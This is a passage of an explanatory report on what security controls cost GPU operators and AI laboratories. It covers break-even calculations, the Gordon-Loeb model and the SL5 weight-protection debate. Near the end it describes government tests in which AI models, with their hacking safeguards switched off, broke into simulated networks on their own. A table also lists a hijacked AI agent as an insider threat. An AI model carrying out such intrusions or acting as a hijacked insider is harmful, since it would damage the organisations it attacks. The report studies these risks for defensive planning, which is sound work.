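| 10 | 15% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 81% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost all | 2.0% |

Testing the agent on one server would therefore miss nearly all of the loss. If every server ran its scan at the same time, only one step a minute would be delayed and the loss would fall back to 0.03%, however many servers the job used. Scans can also run while the job is saving a checkpoint, provided they don't slow the save. The operator should then time the full job with the agents on and off, since a real agent's delays may be longer or less regular than in this example.

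## Choosing controls to match the threat

No operator needs every control. Operators can choose between them by comparing the monetary value of the work lost to each control with the damage it is likely to prevent. The calculation is easy, but the chance of a successful attack and the harm it would do are mostly guesswork. For the most valuable models, people also disagree about whose harm should count.

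### The break-even calculation

To make up for an overhead of *o*, the operator needs *o* ÷ (1 − *o*) more GPUs, so:

**yearly cost of a control = yearly cost of the cluster × o ÷ (1 − o) + staff time + cost of delays**

The control is worth adopting if:

**fall in the yearly chance of a loss × size of the loss > yearly cost of the control**

In mid-October 2026, customers of specialist GPU clouds were paying $2.74 per hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a cluster of 10,000 H100s costs $240 million a year, and a security control with a 3% overhead costs $7.4 million a year ($240 million × 0.03 ÷ 0.97). If a theft would cost the operator $1 billion, the control has to cut the yearly chance of theft by 0.74 percentage points to break even.

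The break-even point depends heavily on the rental price. At $3.53 an hour, the median advertised rate for an H100 that week, it rises to 0.96 points. Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. The table assumes 10,000 GPUs and a $1 billion loss, and leaves out staff time and delays.

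| Overhead | Yearly cost with H100s | Fall in yearly risk needed | Yearly cost with B200s | Fall in yearly risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.4 million | 0.24 points | $8.4 million | 0.84 points |
| 3% | $7.4 million | 0.74 points | $26 million | 2.6 points |
| 10% | $27 million | 2.7 points | $93 million | 9.3 points |
| 30% | $103 million | 10 points | $357 million | 36 points |

Staff time can matter as much as GPU time. In the access-rules example, 200 engineers and their approvers lost a total of 80 hours a day. At an assumed $200 an hour and 250 working days a year, that comes to $4 million a year. If the rules also delayed a new product that would have earned $10 million by a week, the lost staff time and revenue would raise the total cost of a control with a 3% overhead from $7.4 million to $21.4 million that year.

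Nobody can say with confidence that a control lowers the chance of theft from, say, 2.1% to 1.3%. It is easier to start from the break-even point and ask whether the control could plausibly do that much. For the 3% overhead on H100s, the answer depends on how likely theft was to begin with:

| Yearly chance of theft without the control | Share of thefts the control must prevent |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | More than all of them |
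| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 4% |

An operator that thinks theft is very unlikely should therefore reject this control no matter how well it works, but one that expects constant attacks should accept it even if it usually fails.

Few controls work equally well against all attackers, so a control's total benefit is the sum of its reductions in risk from each one. If criminals have a 2% chance of success each year and a hostile state has a 3% chance, a control that stops 80% of the criminals' thefts and 10% of the state's cuts the total risk by about 1.9 percentage points (1.6 from criminals and 0.3 from the state).

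The size of the loss is harder to estimate. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. These figures are a poor measure of the loss because a developer whose weights are stolen still has the model. The developer loses its lead over competitors, and perhaps its customers' trust, while anyone harmed by misuse of the stolen copy bears a separate loss. The loss from theft shrinks as the model ages, and falls to nothing if the developer publishes the weights.

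### When a GPU is worth more than its rent

The formula assumes that the operator can rent replacements for the GPUs it loses. Often it can't. A large training job needs GPUs on the same fast network, and an operator may wait months for more chips or more electricity. The work is then simply lost, and the cost is:

**cost of lost work = yearly value of the cluster's work × o**

Suppose the work on the 10,000 H100s is worth three times their rent, or $720 million a year. A 3% overhead then costs $21.6 million, nearly three times the first estimate. A developer racing its competitors might value the work much more highly, since a slower cluster also delays researchers waiting for results.

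Some GPU time, such as a chatbot's quiet hours at night, is worth less than its rent. An operator that uses one average price for every hour will overestimate the cost of controls that mainly affect quiet periods, such as patching scheduled for the weekend, and underestimate the cost of controls that affect the daily peak.

### Adding up several controls

If controls reduce throughput independently, the shares that remain multiply:

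**combined overhead = 1 − (1 − o₁) × (1 − o₂) × (1 − o₃)**

Overheads of 3%, 5% and 10% combine to 17.1%, slightly less than their sum of 18%.

Some losses overlap. If a tenant has dedicated servers that also form a separate network zone, the two controls may leave the same GPUs idle, and the operator should count those GPUs only once. If a firewall can pass 50 GB per second and an encryptor on the same link can pass 40, the encryptor limits traffic to 40 and the firewall doesn't reduce throughput further.

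Controls can also slow a job more in combination than you would expect from testing each one separately. Suppose that in each step the GPUs calculate for 100 milliseconds while exchanging data in the background, which takes 80 milliseconds. Two controls each make the exchange take 20% longer. With either one on, the exchange takes 96 milliseconds and the job doesn't slow down. With both on, it takes 115 milliseconds, so the GPUs have to wait and throughput falls by 13%. Some controls can't be used together, as was the case with confidential computing and MIG in late 2025.

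The benefits of combined controls are even less likely than their costs to add up. If a thief has to get past two controls in turn, and each stops 90% of attempts, together they stop 99%, provided they fail independently. The controls don't fail independently if one administrator can switch both off.

A thief with a choice of routes will usually take the easiest. Suppose a thief has time to try only one route, and has a 4% chance of success through stolen passwords and a 3% chance through the network. Spending millions to cut the network chance to 0.3% achieves nothing, because the thief would use a password anyway. If the operator also cuts the password chance to 1%, the network work becomes useful, because without it the thief would switch to the network and have a 3% chance of success.

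Security controls have to cover many routes of attack. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of attacks on AI systems, whose nine categories range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. One entry on the list is an additional, less secure copy of the data. A forgotten checkpoint on an ordinary storage server could make an expensive enclave nearly worthless.

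An operator should therefore price whole packages of controls. Once it has a package that covers every serious attack route, it can estimate how removing one control at a time would change the cost and the risk. If removing a control would save more money than it adds in expected losses, the operator doesn't need it.

### What the Gordon-Loeb model adds

The best-known economic model of this problem comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They describe a set of information by three numbers: the chance that someone attacks it (*t*), the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security (*v*), and the resulting loss (*λ*). Spending *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), so:

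**net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × tλ − z**

A firm should keep spending on security until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of spending removes it completely.

They worked out the best level of spending for two families of formulas for *S*. In both, it never exceeded 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra security (*vtλ*), and it was often much lower. In one example, where *tλ* is $400,000, the firm should spend $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss, if an attack is certain to succeed. If attacks would succeed only half the time, the expected loss falls to $200,000 and the firm should spend about $41,000, or 21% of it.

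For the second family, with the same $400,000 at stake, spending is worthwhile only if *v* is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves, for example when so many people know a secret that guarding a few of them barely helps.

The 37% limit has become a popular rule of thumb, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended it to many more formulas, but it does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives an example that meets all of the original assumptions, yet a firm should spend up to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, that share can get arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens when each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left, so the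 firm has little reason to stop halfway. Willemson also points out that nobody has shown that either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes a real system.

Under the rule, an AI laboratory would have a small security budget. With a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 billion, its expected loss is $20 million a year, and 37% of that is $7.4 million. This is about the GPU cost of a single control with a 3% overhead on 10,000 H100s.

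The laboratory would be wrong to treat this as a ceiling. Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not meant for national assets or for losses that could be catastrophic, because it assumes a firm that cares only about average outcomes. A firm that a theft would ruin should pay more than the average loss to avoid it. (The break-even calculation has the same weakness.)

The model also leaves out fixed costs. The first million dollars spent on an isolated network may buy no protection, because a network with one remaining outside connection isn't isolated. And the model assumes a single threat with a fixed chance of attack, whereas a state that fails once will try another way in.

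### A company sharing GPUs among its own teams

The simplest case is a company whose teams share 2,000 H100s that cost $48 million a year. The most likely threats are a careless colleague and an outsider who takes over one team's account. Suppose the worst plausible breach would cost $20 million.

| Control | Cost range | Strength of evidence | Attacker addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of teams on separate servers | 1 to 7% more GPUs | Worked example with assumed demand | An intruder who has taken over one group's servers |
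| MIG for small jobs | 0 to 29% of the compute on each divided GPU | Hardware limits are documented; the loss depends on the jobs | A colleague whose program crashes or takes too much memory |
| A virtual network for each team | Within 1% between pairs of servers | Measured, but not on a full training run | An intruder moving from one team's servers to another's |
| Monthly patching | 0.4 to 1.8% of server time | Calculated from measured update times and assumed draining times | Anyone who exploits a known flaw |
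| Temporary administrator rights | 0.06 to 0.8% of a large training run, plus staff time | Calculated from real failure counts and assumed delays | A thief with a stolen password |

A package with a 2% overhead costs about $1 million a year, so to break even it has to cut the yearly chance of the $20 million breach by 4.9 percentage points. That is plausible if the company would otherwise expect such a breach about once every ten years, because the package would then have to prevent about half of them.

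Giving each team its own hardware is much harder to justify. In the example of ten tenants, full separation took 11 to 34% more GPUs. For this company, that would cost $5.3 million to $16.3 million a year, and to be worth that, separation would have to cut the risk by 26 to 82 percentage points. Confidential computing makes little sense here either, because the company's administrators already work for the owner of the data.

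If a team needs an exception, for example because it handles medical records, the company can put that team on its own servers and leave the other teams in a shared pool.

### A cloud renting to strangers

A public cloud provider has to assume that some tenants are hostile and that others compete with each other. Its customers may not trust its staff either.

| Control | Cost range | Strength of evidence | Attacker addressed |
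|---|---|---|---|
| Whole servers for each tenant | 3.5 surplus GPUs per tenant on average, plus idle reserves | Arithmetic with assumed demand | Another tenant on the same chip or driver |
| Cleaning between tenants | 0.07% of server time if tenants stay 30 days, 6.3% if they stay 8 hours | Worked example | The previous tenant |
| Urgent driver patches | About 3 hours per server each time | Calculated from measured update times | A tenant who breaks out of a container or virtual machine |
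| Confidential computing | About 1 to 14% of inference throughput on recent GPUs with patched software, over 30% in bad cases | Measured, often by companies with an interest in the result | The cloud's own administrators, or an intruder with their powers |
| Separate prompt caches for each account | 5 to 20% of prompt-processing throughput | Measured on two small servers | A customer guessing at another's prompts |

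Urgent patches are the easiest control to justify. Taking 10,000 H100s out of service for three hours loses 30,000 GPU-hours, worth about $82,000. If a break-out that exposed every tenant would cost the cloud $300 million in lost business, the patch pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a break-out by 0.03 percentage points. Even if compensating interrupted customers cost ten times as much as the lost GPU time, the patch would need to cut that chance by only about 0.3 percentage points.

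Whether confidential computing is worth using is less clear. At an overhead of 5%, it would cost $12.6 million a year across the same cluster and would have to cut the risk by 4.2 percentage points to break even. Selling it as an option would probably be better, because only some customers need protection from the cloud provider's staff.

Controls also differ in who bears the loss. A tenant who rents a GPU by the hour pays the same rate when encryption slows it down, so the tenant gets less work done for the money. When GPUs sit idle between tenants, the cloud loses the rent. If a fraction *o* of its GPUs is idle, the cloud has to raise prices by *o* ÷ (1 − *o*) to recover that rent. For example, if dedicated servers leave 5% of the GPUs idle, an H100 has to rent for $2.88 an hour instead of $2.74. Customers can easily compare prices, but they can't easily check whether a cloud cleans its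 servers properly, which gives clouds some reason to skimp on controls that customers can't check.

### A laboratory protecting frontier weights from states

The third operator trains the most capable models and wants to stop the best-resourced governments from stealing the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes such an attack as comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything public.

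| Control | Cost range | Strength of evidence | Attacker addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound bandwidth cap | Close to zero for research done inside the boundary, 74% of output for ten servers sending out plain text | Worked examples; no developer has published results | A thief who already controls the servers |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | 10 to 19% of training throughput | Measured on one server, with chips that fall short of the draft standard | Someone who taps the links |
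| Each weight enclave in one building | The largest run takes up to three times as long with three equal sites | Worked example | A state that can intercept traffic between sites |
| Signed code and no interactive shells | A one-hour fix takes 13 hours | Worked example with invented delays | An insider, or a hijacked AI agent |
| Two-person access and intensive vetting | Under 1% of GPU time with good automation; staff time unknown | Calculated for access delays, unmeasured for vetting | A bribed, threatened or planted employee |
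| Strict separation of research projects | Possibly a large share of research speed | Expert opinion and press reports | An insider stealing ideas |

The evidence is weakest for the largest losses. Most studies measure throughput losses of a few per cent on one server, while estimates of the effects on research speed are guesses. A laboratory therefore has good reason to run its own trials before it commits to a full package of controls.

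Suppose the laboratory has 100,000 B200s, which would rent for $8.3 billion a year, and the full package has an overhead of 25%. Replacing the lost work would cost $2.8 billion a year. If theft of the model would cost the laboratory $10 billion, the package has to cut the yearly probability of theft by 28 percentage points to break even, which is hard to believe. But if theft would also do $90 billion of harm to other people, for instance because a hostile government used the model to attack power grids, the total loss would be $100 billion and a cut of 2.8 percentage points would be enough.

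These figures are invented, but they show why the laboratory and the public can look at the same package and reach opposite conclusions.

### The dispute over market incentives

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) presents the arguments for and against government intervention.

People who would leave security to the companies point out that developers already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property, and that many have the money and expertise to do it. Several have published security commitments. They add that strict rules might favour big companies over small ones. If the rules slow American laboratories down, competitors in China that face no such rules could catch up, erasing the advantage that protecting the weights was meant to preserve. They also consider it risky to require the strictest controls now,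 because nobody has measured their full burden.

Those who want outside pressure reply that market incentives don't account for most of the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a future war. The weakness doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to spend money preventing it. Competition makes this worse, because a laboratory that alone accepts a large slowdown falls behind its rivals. On this view, common rules could reduce the competitive disadvantage of security, at least among the companies that have to follow them.

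Both arguments can be right. Competition gives each company a reason to protect its weights and a reason not to let protection slow it down. The first reason is probably enough to get companies to adopt controls with little overhead, such as patching. It is a much weaker reason to adopt controls that greatly slow research and mainly protect outsiders.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid and payment cards. They then compared four approaches for AI:

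| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood that developers comply | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They found little public data on how secure companies became under each regime, and relatively few of the people they interviewed worked at AI laboratories. They conclude that the choice depends mainly on how dangerous one expects AI to become.

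The case studies also contain warnings for supporters of regulation. The electricity industry's voluntary rules did not bind some companies until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. Enforcement also needs staff, and the office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while data breaches rose sharply. Delays in approving cloud services for government use led some agencies to use unapproved ones, so a slow approval process can reduce security.

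### Keeping stronger security ready without using it

To avoid part of the dispute, Nevo proposes that the government and the laboratories develop the tools for SL5 now, without having to switch them all on. They could then protect a model quickly if it became vital to national security. Nevo argues that this preparation does not in itself slow AI progress.

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard therefore starts with the items that take longest, such as buildings, staff vetting and security features in the chips themselves. The chip features take years to develop, and a laboratory that hasn't influenced a chip's design can't add them afterwards.

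As a rough estimate of what this readiness might be worth, suppose the laboratory above could prepare for $300 million a year, while running the full package would cost $2.8 billion a year. The laboratory sees a 50% chance that in three years it will have a model that a state would go to great lengths to steal. From that point, building the protection would take three years without preparation and six months with it.

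Preparation therefore avoids two and a half years of exposure. If the chance of theft were 10% a year, the chance over that whole period would be about 23%. With $30 billion at stake and a 50% chance that the need arises, preparation would save about $3.5 billion on average. Three years of preparation would cost $900 million, while running the full package for those three years would cost $8.3 billion.

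Even if a laboratory is ready to activate its controls, the model is exposed during the six months that activation takes, and the laboratory cannot recover any weights copied before it finishes. The laboratory also has to decide to activate before the danger is obvious, when its competitors may not be doing the same. Staff who have never worked on an isolated network would have to learn how while the laboratory was responding to the threat, so preparation would have to include regular practice.

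Nevo expects full-scale secure data centres to need government support and tens of billions of dollars, far more than the $300 million a year in the example. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large new ones. These could do useful work for the government while the builders learned what the controls cost.

The case for SL5 comes from a fairly small circle. Nevo led the 2024 RAND study that defined the levels, and also advised on Mitch and colleagues' report. The Task Force took its definition of SL5 from the same study. But security chiefs and engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft standard, so at least some people inside the leading laboratories take the goal seriously. (The draft says that contributing doesn't imply agreement with all of it.)

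### Revising the threat estimate

Every calculation above depends on the chance of attack, which became much harder to estimate in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks on their own. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, which AISI says it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

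AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test. The network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

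The test shows that hacking that recently took a team of experts can now cost very little, at least for someone who has a model without safeguards. It doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to steal from a well-run AI laboratory, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

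AI's hacking ability has grown faster than forecast. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that trend. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

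Real attacks took longer to increase. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen attacks rise since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, which strengthens the case for basic, low-overhead controls at all three operators. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

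This can reverse an operator's decision. If the operator put the yearly chance of theft at 1% in April, the 3% overhead in the first example was justified only if the control would stop at least 74% of thefts. If the operator now puts the chance at 3%, stopping 25% is enough. Overheads also change, as they did with the software patches for confidential computing, so an operator that rejected a control based on older figures has reason to reconsider it.

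An annual review is probably too slow, so it makes more sense to repeat the calculation with each new generation of models and after any serious breach at a similar company. OpenAI did something like this before releasing Astra. Early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, so OpenAI stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls.

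Rapid progress also leaves little margin in the six-month target for SL5. AISI reported the first success on its easier network only about eight months before it reported on the hardest one. A laboratory that started activating SL5 right after the first report and met the target would have finished about two months before the second.
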